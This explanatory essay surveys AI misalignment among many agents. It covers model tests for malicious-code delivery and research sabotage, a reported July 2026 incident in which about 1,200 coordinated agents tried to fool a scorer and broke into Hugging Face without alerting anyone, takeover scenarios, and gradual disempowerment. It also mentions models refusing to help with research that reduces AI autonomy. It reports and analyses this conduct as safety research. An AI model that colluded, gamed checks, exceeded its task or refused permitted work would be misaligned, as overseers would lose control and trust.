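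To find out how general the behaviour was, they ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. The other four did so in at most 1 per cent. Low rates are not always reassuring. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver the code, but in its reasoning it mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm the code would do. Anthropic's newer models had very low rates, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

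Mythos 5 behaved the same way across many scenarios, which is better evidence of a lasting tendency than a single incident could be. But the tendency is to finish whatever task it has, and all the tasks were cybersecurity challenges. The results don't suggest that the agent carries an aim from one task to the next.

The behaviour could be a case of goal misgeneralisation. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have generalised well to answering questions and less well to long, difficult tasks. But if the training rewarded finished tasks however the model finished them, reward hacking would be the better description. Scoring the behaviour on the measure used in training would show which description fits, but the researchers didn't have that information.

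Scheming is harder to test for, because an agent that hides its aims has a reason to behave well in any test it recognises. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models (Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5) in the role of a research assistant at an AI company. Each model had to help monitor or change the behaviour of an AI model, sometimes itself, and could sabotage the work by doing it badly. An automated grader flagged some runs as sabotage, but people reviewed a sample of these and found only false alarms.

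Souly and colleagues warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident no one will catch it. Sonnet 4.5's output mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5 per cent of runs without written reasoning and 36.3 per cent with it. For the early version of Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7 and 17.1 per cent.

The study therefore found no hidden lasting goal in these models, but it couldn't rule one out. It did find what looks like an open preference. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with research that would reduce models' autonomy, and whether they refused generally depended on the research's purpose. A preference that appears across different tasks is more like a lasting goal than a shortcut in one task is. But an agent that openly refuses isn't scheming, and its overseers can respond to the refusal.

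An agent's willingness to scheme is different from its ability to scheme. *SchemeArena* (2026) examined when agents scheme voluntarily, how well they succeed when given guidance, and whether scheming in their written reasoning leads to scheming in their actions. An agent that schemes successfully after someone has told it how has shown ability, but it may have no goal of its own that scheming would serve. The models in these experiments, such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are much older than those in AISI's July tests.

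### Measuring misalignment across a population

Tests on a single agent can't show how goals conflict across a city of people and agents. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of this conflict, adapted from a model of public controversy. The measure treats people and AI agents alike and is calculated separately for each "problem area", such as rent levels or road safety. Misalignment in an area is the probability that two randomly chosen members of the population have conflicting goals there.

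The calculation is simple when any two goals either agree completely or exclude each other:

misalignment in an area = conflicting pairs ÷ all pairs

Suppose the population consists of six residents and four AI agents that help run the housing budget. These ten members can form 45 pairs, and they have goals in three areas.

| Problem area | Goals | Conflicting pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | All ten want damp flats repaired quickly | 0 of 45 | 0 |
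| Payments | Six residents want an official to approve each payment; four agents aim to pay without waiting | 24 of 45 | 0.53 |
| Building site | Three residents and two agents favour the north; three residents and two agents favour the south | 25 of 45 | 0.56 |

The score for the whole population is 0.36, the average over the three areas. Kierans and colleagues give one half as the upper limit for two evenly matched goals, but this holds only for large populations. The building site's score is slightly above one half because no one is paired with themselves, which affects the score more in a small group.

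In the full version of the measure, two goals can conflict to any degree from 0 to 1, and members can give an area different weights depending on how much they care about it. The measure multiplies the conflict between two members by the square root of the product of their weights. If the residents gave payments a weight of only 0.25 and the agents gave them a weight of 1, every conflict in that area would count for half, and the score would fall from 0.53 to 0.27. The lower score is reasonable if the residents don't mind, but misleading if they give payments little thought because nobody has told them what the agents are doing.

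Kierans and colleagues give an example with a shopper, a retailer and the retailer's recommendation system. For groceries, where the system saves the shopper time, the goals of all three mostly align and the misalignment score is 0.09. For household goods, where the system encourages impulse purchases that the shopper regrets, the score is 0.42. The conflict between the shopper and the system is 0.1 for groceries and 0.9 for household goods.

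Two parties can thus be aligned on one matter and opposed on another, which Kierans and colleagues call the "strange bedfellows" effect. In the housing example, two agents agree with a resident who favours the northern site but oppose that resident on payments. If the resident trusts them because they support that site, they may gain a freedom over payments that the resident never wanted to give them. Good behaviour in one area is also weak evidence of how an agent will behave in another. An agent that has handled repairs well for years may still have a goal about payments that no one has had a chance to notice.

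The measure has two weaknesses as a test of whether AI agents are opposed to people. It requires knowledge of each member's goals, and Kierans and colleagues leave open how to learn them. It also counts all conflicts the same way, whoever is involved. Payments and the building site have almost the same score, even though every resident disagrees with every agent about payments, while the site divides both groups. Counting only pairs of one resident and one agent would show the difference, because all 24 such pairs conflict over payments but only 12 conflict over the site.

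Copying agents makes this second weakness much worse. Suppose the city expands from four agents to 994, all with the same goal about payments, while the number of residents stays at six. Nearly every random pair consists of two agents that agree, so the score for payments falls from 0.53 to about 0.01. By this measure, the population is almost perfectly aligned, although every resident still disagrees with every agent.

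## When agents act together

The 994 housing agents that aim to pay bills without waiting for an official have the same goal, but they may not be acting together. Each could be working through its own files without knowing that the others exist. Once agents can exchange messages, or affect one another through prices and shared equipment, the group can do things that no test of a single agent would have predicted.

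### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. Suppose two of the city's housing agents are both trying to find a homeless family a room for the night. Each sees that the other has opened the case, assumes the other will book a room and moves on, so the family has nowhere to sleep.

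*Conflict* occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Suppose the agents of two neighbouring cities bid against each other for the same 200 flats. The rent rises until both cities house fewer families than if they had split the flats.

*Collusion* is cooperation where people want competition. The thousand agents bidding for the town's pipe contract might all start bidding high, with the firms taking turns to win. The word also applies to agents that work together against their own employers, as when an agent that audits payments covers up for the agent that makes them.

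Hammond and colleagues point out that conflict can arise even when every agent serves its own user faithfully. Small errors can also grow in a group. If one agent misreads a rent figure, the mistake is a nuisance, but if fifty agents copy the figure into their own calculations, the city may base its whole budget on it.

### Seven agents and one shared resource

Agents can get in one another's way without any hostility, because they all want the same thing at the same time. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) tested this with seven agents competing for a resource that could serve between one and six of them at once. The resource might be charging points for electric cars or a hospital's wireless channel.

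In each round, every agent either tried to use the resource or held back. If the number trying was within capacity, those who tried gained a point and the others lost one. If too many tried, those who held back gained the point. The agents didn't know the capacity or how many competitors they had. Each ran a small language model that read the numbers of attempts in recent rounds and predicted the next one. Software outside the model then worked out the agent's chance of trying:

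chance of trying = p × f + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

Here f is the model's forecast probability that demand will stay within capacity, and p is the agent's tendency to follow that forecast. If f is 0.8, an agent with a p of 1 tries 80 per cent of the time, and an agent with a p of 0 does the opposite and tries 20 per cent of the time.

Johnson compared five versions of the population. In the simplest, the agents were identical and never learned. Other versions added learning from past rewards, a mix of different models, or both. The most complex also let agents sense one another and form groups with similar dispositions. He ran each of the three mixed-model versions 20 times at every capacity, with 500 rounds per run, and calculated the results for the two versions with identical agents.

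When the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents, the simplest population overloaded it least. Above that level, the mixed populations that learned did best and rarely overloaded it. The switch came at about the same ratio of capacity to agents with 11 agents as with 15.

The explanation is mostly arithmetic. Agents that learned and formed groups usually split into two opposed blocs of three and one loner. If three agents try to use a resource together, they overload one with room for two but fit into one with room for four. Agents that act independently rarely all try at once. If seven agents each try with a probability of two in seven, they overload a resource with room for two in about 32 per cent of rounds.

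Some agents did very well even though the system as a whole failed. When there was room for only one agent, the most elaborate population overloaded the resource in 91.5 per cent of rounds, yet its forecast-following agents won 84.2 per cent of the time. The owner of one of these agents, checking only their own device, would have thought everything was working.

The experiment is small, and its title overstates what it tested. The "intelligence" that made things worse was variety, learning and grouping. The models had only 124 to 410 million parameters, and the agents formed groups by a rule that Johnson wrote. The simplest population also had a built-in advantage because its agents made attempts at a rate that put average demand exactly at capacity.

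Johnson replies that small models are realistic, because cars at a junction will run such models locally in groups of about 3 to 15. He also cites tests by Mori and colleagues in which larger commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse in the same game. If the result carries over to public services, a court with too few hearing slots could become harder to use as every applicant's agent gets better at competing for them. But a court can assign slots by queue or lottery, an option Johnson's agents didn't have.

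### Goals that spread from agent to agent

A fifth form of divergence occurs when a goal arises among a group of agents or passes from one agent to another. Of the other four, reward hacking, goal misgeneralisation and scheming come from an agent's training, while social misalignment comes from what its owner wants.

An agent's next action depends on its record as well as its weights, and messages from other agents become part of that record. An agent may therefore treat another agent's request as an instruction, even though the sender has no authority to give one. Suppose an agent that handles housing complaints tells the others that "we" are closing all complaints by Friday. Some of them adopt the deadline and pass it on, and by Wednesday fifty agents are working towards a target that no official set.

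A group of agents can also develop a goal that no single person or agent set. Several agents might build a shared list of landlords because each needs it, and then start protecting the list from officials who want to correct it. Hammond and colleagues use the term "emergent agency" for goals or abilities that appear in a group even though its parts are harmless on their own.

Running an affected agent again without the other agents' messages could show whether a goal has spread to it. If the agent no longer pursues the goal, the goal came from the group; otherwise it came from the agent's weights or instructions. Tests on isolated agents can't find misalignment that comes from the group before release. Switching off the agent that introduced the goal may not help, since the other agents carry on and the messages remain.

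### The July 2026 incident

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of AI agents forming a group against their developer's intentions. The main sources are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the METR investigation, three outside researchers examined the records of about 1,300 agents, and AI agents did much of the reading.

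On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. Each agent had to attack a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation. Some of the tasks appear to be impossible, because the flaw doesn't give access to the data. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved.

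Late on 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task noticed that it could leave short notes in a service that other agents also used, and it asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board. About 95 per cent of the agents were instances of a single research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents often understood messages that seemed far too terse to make sense on their own. METR suggests this was because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

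#### A shared project and a shared mistake

The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without exploiting the flaw. But after reading the paper that describes the test, they came to believe that an automated scorer would check how they had got the answer and fail them for cheating. From then on, much of the board's work went into finding a way to fool this scorer.

OpenAI hadn't switched on any scorer like the one the agents feared, so they could have passed by handing in the answers they already had. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days on a problem that came from a mistaken belief. Their numbers didn't help them discover the mistake, because they had read the same paper and nearly all ran on the same weights.

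#### How the agents divided the work

One agent became the board's main organiser. It had the same task as the agent that had posted the first request for help, but much more computing budget left, so the older agent sent it a file of notes and handed over its projects. The organiser sent out hundreds of assignments. Agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that began with the organiser.

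The agents also developed rules. An agent could own a piece of shared work, ask others to hold off or veto a plan. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages in a way others could verify. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. Another agent looked up what the group had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. The owner later returned and thanked that agent.

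Other attempts at coordination failed. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when none did. Another found that someone had overwritten its work although it had asked them to wait. Both failures happened within a group that was colluding against its developer.

#### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some experiments were dangerous for the agent that ran them, because a mistake could end its run or make its task impossible. The organiser appointed recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents whose budgets had nearly run out. One agent that had promised to take part tried to put it off for two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the result could save hundreds of agents. The reluctant agent noted that its "gut" was against giving up its remaining budget, but decided that fairness to the others came first.

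METR describes such decisions as altruistic, but many of the volunteers had little to lose. They had already seen the answer to their task in a way they thought the scorer would penalize, so they expected to fail anyway. The agent that invented one of the risky experiments prepared to run it, calculated that the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit, and removed it minutes before finishing. Still, at least one volunteer had a very large budget left, and METR didn't notice agents trying to free-ride on the group's work.

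#### Joining the attack

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the search for information about the scorer. Some agents thought the company's private data might include records of earlier tests. On the morning of 11 July, after one agent had found a way in and another had confirmed it, hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined. About 700 agents took part in all. They included more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, though some of these may have taken part only briefly.

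METR had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the researchers didn't check the labels in detail.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution to the task or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gain access or equipment the group could share | 66 |
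| See what might turn up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment or take a share of the work | 25 |
| Reset the practice program | 25 |
| Help other agents or strengthen the group | 21 |

Most of these agents already had a reason to join, since they wanted to pass their own test. The board mainly spread a means of doing so. The risky experiments are better evidence that some agents had adopted the group's success as a goal, because the volunteers couldn't benefit from the results.

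The agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another proposed on the board that it email a researcher to ask for access to data. A third agent vetoed this as manipulation, and the agent that had proposed it complied. Agents could therefore restrain each other as well as encourage each other, but they very rarely used restraint.

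No agent alerted a human. METR's search found between three and six that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no one to report to, and others treated the message board as the proper authority. This gives an institution little reason to expect that one of its agents will report wrongdoing by the others, especially if they all run on the same model.

### What caused the agents to cooperate

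According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI*, the company attributed the incident to four patterns of misalignment: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

OpenAI's technical report gives evidence for each. The company found that training rewards had reinforced cheating and attempts to use equipment outside the task. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Agents with more room to reason were more likely to take part. OpenAI also says messages from other agents drew some agents away from their own goals.

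The unauthorised communication probably began with OpenAI training its models to share work through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool found other ways to exchange information, and the rewards reinforced this too. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents passing data to one another, rose sharply.

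Agents had used an earlier message board since May. OpenAI erased it on 6 July while repairing the service, before the staff in charge of the response understood its importance. Two days later, agents built a new one. OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier board was in use, so the habit of using a board may have remained in the model's weights after the messages were erased.

Infosecurity Magazine also quotes the security specialist Cris Thomas, who blames the people who designed the experiment, lowered the safeguards and kept it running. He is right that the agents didn't choose those conditions, but their behaviour is no less informative, because other organisations will also give agents impossible tasks and leave security gaps.

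### The takeover argument

Karnofsky's argument from numbers left open whether AI agents would coordinate. A version that includes coordination has five premises:

1. People run a very large number of capable AI agents.
2. Many of these agents share an aim that conflicts with what people want.
3. They coordinate to pursue it.
4. Together they have, or can get, the means to overpower people.
5. No one stops them in time, including governments, companies and other AI systems.

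If all five premises hold, AI agents could take control away from people. The first is the easiest to accept because existing chips can run so many instances.

The July incident gives some support to the second. Hundreds of agents came to share an aim that OpenAI didn't want them to have, and nobody had to persuade most of them, because they had similar weights and were stuck on similar tasks. But their aim was to pass a test, whereas a takeover would require a lasting aim that controlling people would help achieve.

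The evidence for the third premise is much stronger. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart organised themselves within hours and achieved things that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done, even if it were very long-lived. They also got in each other's way, and by 13 July they still hadn't found a general method for fooling the scorer.

The fourth premise goes far beyond the incident, because breaking into a company's servers, though serious, falls far short of controlling an army or a country's power supply. The agents also depended on OpenAI's computers. Early on 12 July, a large share of the runs ended at the same moment for reasons METR couldn't establish. By then, all eleven agents that METR's analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped, and activity fell sharply.

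Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out on 13 July, so the incident doesn't show that agents can defeat a determined response. It does weaken the hope that AI systems will keep one another in check, since instances of two different models worked together and none of them raised the alarm. But both models came from the same developer, so the incident provides little evidence of how rival companies' agents would behave.

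#### Cotra's reading

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three researchers who investigated the incident, later wrote that it felt to her like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the reward hacking known six months earlier. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, but found a large organisation whose projects outlasted its members.

Cotra describes a possible takeover that begins inside an AI company. After another jump of similar size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deception, agents might try to keep a hidden group running on the company's computers. She thinks leading agents will probably be capable of this within six months. The group could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed more of its work to agents, the group could gain control of how the company builds its next models. By then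 governments and armed forces might depend on those models, and the group could seize power by force.

Her "50%" describes how far she thinks AI agents have come along a path, not a probability, and no one has measured the path's length. The six months apply only to the ability to take the first step. Her comparison is most persuasive about the change in scale, because earlier cases of reward hacking mostly involved one agent altering a test or looking up an answer.

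#### Replies to the argument

The setting was arguably unusual, since OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, large budgets and no production safeguards. In its preliminary experiments, adding the software and instructions that it uses in its products cut the rate at which agents attacked systems outside the task by a factor of more than 100, which is good evidence that the behaviour depends on the setting. But a hundredfold reduction still leaves some attacks when companies run millions of agents, and impossible tasks also occur outside cybersecurity tests. The first notes in May came from agents on other kinds of training task, one of which needed a protein database file that the agent couldn't reach.

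Another reply is that the agents cooperated because OpenAI had trained them to, which makes a deeper loyalty to one another less likely. That isn't very reassuring, because developers can't easily remove the habit. They want agents that share work, so they have to teach them to cooperate only when people approve.

There is also no sign that the agents had long-term aims or intended to control OpenAI or anyone else. METR found that they often reasoned about deceiving automated checks but rarely, and only weakly, about hiding from people. But its investigation didn't cover whether they would have done worse things in other circumstances. A group can also pursue a project for longer than any of its members. The first organiser passed its work to a successor, and agents that found the board after 13 July took up the earlier agents' practice of signing messages.

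The most general reply is that the argument depends on a long chain of assumptions. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five premises has a 70 per cent chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all five are true is then 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. At 90 per cent each it is 59 per cent, and at 50 per cent each it is about 3 per cent. Someone can therefore find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

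Before multiplying the probabilities, one must estimate each premise's chance given the earlier ones, which can be higher than its chance alone. A group that coordinates well is more likely to gain the means it needs and to avoid detection. The July incident should therefore raise one's estimate for the third premise a good deal and for the later ones somewhat. It doesn't justify expecting a takeover, because the evidence for a lasting shared aim and for sufficient means remains weak.

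### Designing institutions for AI agents

If the same agents behave differently in different settings, changing the setting may be as useful as changing the agents. Törnberg (2026) opens *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* with the July incident and proposes that researchers design and test institutions for populations of AI agents. He draws on research into how groups produce reliable knowledge and how communities manage shared resources, especially the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom.

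Human institutions rely on conditions that AI agents may not meet. Scientists review papers partly out of professional duty and concern for their reputation. The person or organisation that runs an agent can copy it, replace it or run it under a new name, so reputation is a weaker incentive for agents. Two agents may also share a model and its errors, so their judgements may be less independent than those of two human reviewers. Törnberg therefore wants to hold whoever runs the agents accountable and to record which model produced each piece of work.

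He sets out seven principles and applies them to science done by AI agents.

| Principle | Example from scientific publishing | Weakness or open question |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Operators earn the right to submit papers by having their agents review others | Agents may write superficial reviews or trade favours |
| Accountable authority | Editors keep their powers only if they perform well, and authors can appeal | Editors may become cautious, and power may collect among established ones |
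| Separate functions | One process judges whether a finding is sound, and another how much attention it deserves | The two processes may be hard to coordinate |
| Independent views | Reviewers use different models and record their judgements before seeing others' | Researchers don't know how much sharing of information helps |
| Criticism and correction | Published findings remain provisional, and replications earn rewards | Agents may raise pointless or strategic objections |
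| Human direction | People set goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose their methods | Agents may pursue measurable progress and neglect unexpected discoveries |
| Learning and adaptation | People compare rules by experiment and revise them | Rules that work separately may fail together |

Törnberg proposes testing these principles by giving matched populations of agents the same models, tasks and resources but different rules. For instance, agents in one population might have to review papers before submitting their own, while agents in the other review only if they choose to. Researchers could give both populations papers with known errors and count how many each finds. Such comparisons are nearly impossible with people, because two countries or two universities differ in far more than one rule.

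He would measure what a population can achieve separately from whether it keeps to the goals and limits people have set. The July incident shows why both measurements are necessary, since institutions that help agents find the truth can also help them pursue the wrong goal. The agents' board had owners, vetoes and a record of past decisions, but no independent check on their belief about the scorer. With better criticism and correction, they might have discovered that the scorer they feared didn't exist, and they would then have cheated successfully on the first day.

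The proposal has no results yet. Törnberg designed and runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents that applies five of the principles, but he presents it as an illustration. He declares his role in it as a competing interest. He also acknowledges that experiments can test whether agents keep to a goal but not whether the goal is legitimate, which people still have to decide.

Agents may also find ways around the rules, as Törnberg expects. In July, OpenAI's formal rule was isolation, and the agents replaced it with an institution of their own. Rules for reviewing, voting or appealing will have little effect on agents that can settle matters elsewhere, so the people who run an institution with such rules also need to know where else its members talk.

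## Why institutions serve people, and what changes when AI agents do the work

People could lose control of their institutions to AI agents that only do the jobs their owners give them, without the shared aim and coordination that a takeover requires. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people largely because they need people's help to function, and that AI could end this dependence one job at a time.

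Handing a job to an agent does not by itself disempower people. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A mayor who lets an agent draft the budget has lost little influence if she can reject the draft and her staff can write another.

### Explicit and implicit influence

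People have explicit influence over an institution when they act to change what it does, for example by voting, boycotting a company or going on strike. They have implicit influence when the institution has to consider their wishes because it needs them to work, fight, pay taxes and obey. A government that wants police to fire on a crowd needs officers willing to do it, and knowing this may stop it from giving the order. Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit influence may matter more than explicit influence, and that people overlook it because no one has ever lived without it.

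Explicit influence often depends on implicit influence. Workers choose to strike, but a strike only hurts an employer who needs their labor. Even a vote may depend on implicit influence. A president who loses an election and refuses to leave can stay only as long as soldiers, civil servants and taxpayers keep cooperating.

### The six claims

The argument of Kulveit and colleagues consists of six claims:

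1. Governments, economies and other large systems now broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems in line with their wishes through explicit and implicit influence.
3. If the systems come to rely less on human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
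5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes. In the extreme case they couldn't even keep themselves alive.

The first claim can hold even if present institutions are unjust. Governments have seized property, taken away rights and committed genocide. But because even the worst of them needed people, their subjects kept some influence, and regimes that couldn't meet basic needs tended to fall.

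### How people could lose influence over the economy

Wages have made up about 60 per cent of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Most people earn money by producing things for other people, then spend it on what they want, so companies have to make things people want. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to tasks that machines couldn't do. The argument that AI could weaken companies' reason to serve people applies if AI can do those tasks too.

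Suppose one furniture maker lets agents choose its suppliers and set its prices, while a competitor has managers check every decision. The checks make the competitor slower and more expensive, so it loses customers until it copies its rival or closes. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, but few such requirements apply to agents. Young people who expect agents to take over furniture design stop studying it, which leaves companies with fewer designers to hire and more reason to use agents. As wages become a smaller share of the economy, companies gain less from serving people who live on wages.

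Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows, labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Wages don't have to fall to zero, because they approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. If that cost stays high enough, people could earn a decent living even though their wages made up almost none of national income.

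Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for an outcome in which people are comfortable but direct a shrinking share of economic activity. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because companies run by AI outbid them for land and energy.

### A state that lives on AI profits

Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, with $80 billion coming from taxes on workers' wages and purchases and $20 billion from taxes on company profits. Twenty years later, AI agents do most of the country's work. The government now raises $120 billion, with $10 billion coming from workers and $110 billion from taxes on the profits of companies that run agents. It may spend the extra money on its citizens, but it would lose much less revenue than before by ignoring them.

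| Who refuses to cooperate | What the government loses at first | What it loses twenty years later |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of workers, for a month | About $1.7 billion in taxes, and many services stop | About $0.2 billion, and agents keep most services running |
| Soldiers and police | Its means of enforcing the law | Little, if machines do most of their work |
| Voters | The next election | The next election, if officials respect the result |
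| The company that pays the most profit tax, by moving abroad | $2 billion a year | $55 billion a year |

The last row assumes that this company's share of all profit taxes rises from a tenth to half. Its owners could then threaten the government with a larger loss than any union could. The suppliers of its chips and electricity would also have leverage, as would any soldiers the government couldn't replace.

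The government would also earn less by investing in people. If it spends $10,000 training a nurse and this raises her lifetime pay by $50,000, a 30 per cent tax brings back $15,000. If competition from agents cuts her gain to $5,000, the tax brings back only $1,500. Drago argues in *The Intelligence Curse* that rulers who live on income from AI will stop earning a return on investments such as education. They might still pay for the nurse's training because voters want nurses or officials care about patients, but they would no longer have a financial reason to.

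The state depends on people to pay taxes, to staff its army and police, and to write, interpret and apply its laws. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate the security and legal work because agents are cheaper, because rival states will do the same, and because agents don't refuse orders on grounds of conscience. Politicians might still pass the laws, but they would rely on AI to draft them and to explain what existing ones mean.

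### What resource-rich states show

A rentier state is one that lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil rather than on taxes from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite such states as evidence that a government becomes more independent of its citizens when it needs them less. People who pay no taxes have less reason to demand a say in how the state spends its money, and the government can use the resource income to keep the army and the elite loyal.

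Research is divided on whether oil has this effect. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that dependence on oil went with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing dependence on resources didn't make them more authoritarian. Some oil-rich countries may have had autocratic rulers for reasons that predate the discovery of oil.

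Citizens of rentier states aren't always poor. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent oil money on public jobs, subsidies and health care for citizens, many of whom live comfortably but have little say in who governs them. The two countries are therefore better examples of relative disempowerment than of poverty. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the tokens that AI models process, is wrong about both when it claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

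Norway is the best-known exception. It found large oil fields in 1969 and remained a democracy. The government puts its oil income into a public fund and aims to spend no more than the fund's expected return, about 3 per cent a year. A reader of the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* objects that comparing Norway with the Congo can't prove that good institutions made the difference, because the countries differ in too many other ways.

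Norway shows that a government can get much of its money from a source other than its citizens' work and still answer to them. It already had free elections, strong unions and a capable civil service when the oil money arrived, and today's democracies would have the same advantage if AI profits replaced wages. But most Norwegians still have jobs and pay taxes, so their government still needs them. Even the most autocratic oil states need people to serve as soldiers and officials. Oil states are therefore useful evidence about how governments behave when they rely less on citizens for money, but they don't show what happens when a government can also replace its soldiers and officials.

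### Culture without human carriers

Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, habits and art as things that spread from person to person and compete for attention. Harmful ideas can spread widely, but an idea that ruins the people who hold it has tended to disappear with them. This limit would weaken if AI systems could keep an idea alive without human believers.

An early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. People could then get models from other companies to behave like Sydney with a few lines of instructions. The character did little harm, and it spread partly because models could reproduce it so easily.

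People may lose influence over culture well before AI agents work without them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people working alone will first compete with teams of a person and an AI assistant. If those teams win because they are faster, and their work expresses different values from that of people working alone, the values in published work will shift even though every piece has a human author.

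### How a loss in one area weakens the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which governments might restrain companies, and voters might restrain governments, can also do damage. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to influence both laws and public attitudes to smoking.

In the country that lives on AI profits, the damage might spread like this. People who have lost their wages ask the government for an income. The government pays them, which protects their livelihoods but makes them depend more on its goodwill at a time when it depends less on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden. Meanwhile, the largest AI company buys newspapers and pays for campaigns that praise automation. Voters elect a government that relaxes the rules on replacing workers, and more people lose their wages.

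*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process could also start with culture, because people use the values they learn from it to govern the economy and the state. The paper cites the effect of social media algorithms on politics as evidence, but researchers still disagree about how large that effect has been.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson asks why the economy, the state and culture wouldn't keep one another serving people fairly well, if they do so now and reinforce one another. The connections alone don't determine whether they will. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also requires a push towards replacing people in all three areas at once, which they find in the savings and advantages that AI offers companies, governments and individuals.

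### People can own the capital

Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages, but denies that this would disempower humanity. By default, people will own the data centres, so their income would grow with the economy, and AI advisers could invest it for them. Even if agents earned money of their own, competition among copies might push their pay down to their running costs, and governments could tax anything above that.

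In the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit replies that it is hard to hold a fair share of a radically changing economy, and that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. He returns to this in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), which criticizes economists' forecasts for a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do practically any mental work. He points out that most property is a row in a database kept by a state or a company. An economic model that assumes secure property therefore also assumes something about who holds power.

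A reply on Kulveit's behalf adds that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Another participant answers that these legal limits would restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they give AI no advantage. That is right, but they do favor the people who are allowed to invest.

Davidson expects economic power to become much more concentrated, so his objection is strong against the claim that all people would lose power but weak against the claim that most would. A society in which a few thousand owners make the important decisions has lost most of its ability to decide collectively. Davidson suggests that a government could give everyone a stake in the market and let them spend only the returns. This would spread ownership without yearly payments from the state, though people would still need the state to protect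 their stakes.

### Pensioners vote without working

Pensioners seem to show that people can keep political power without economic power. They have stopped working and can't strike, yet many elected governments are afraid to cut their pensions. Arbel and colleagues similarly argue that people in general would keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and could use it to share out the gains from automation.

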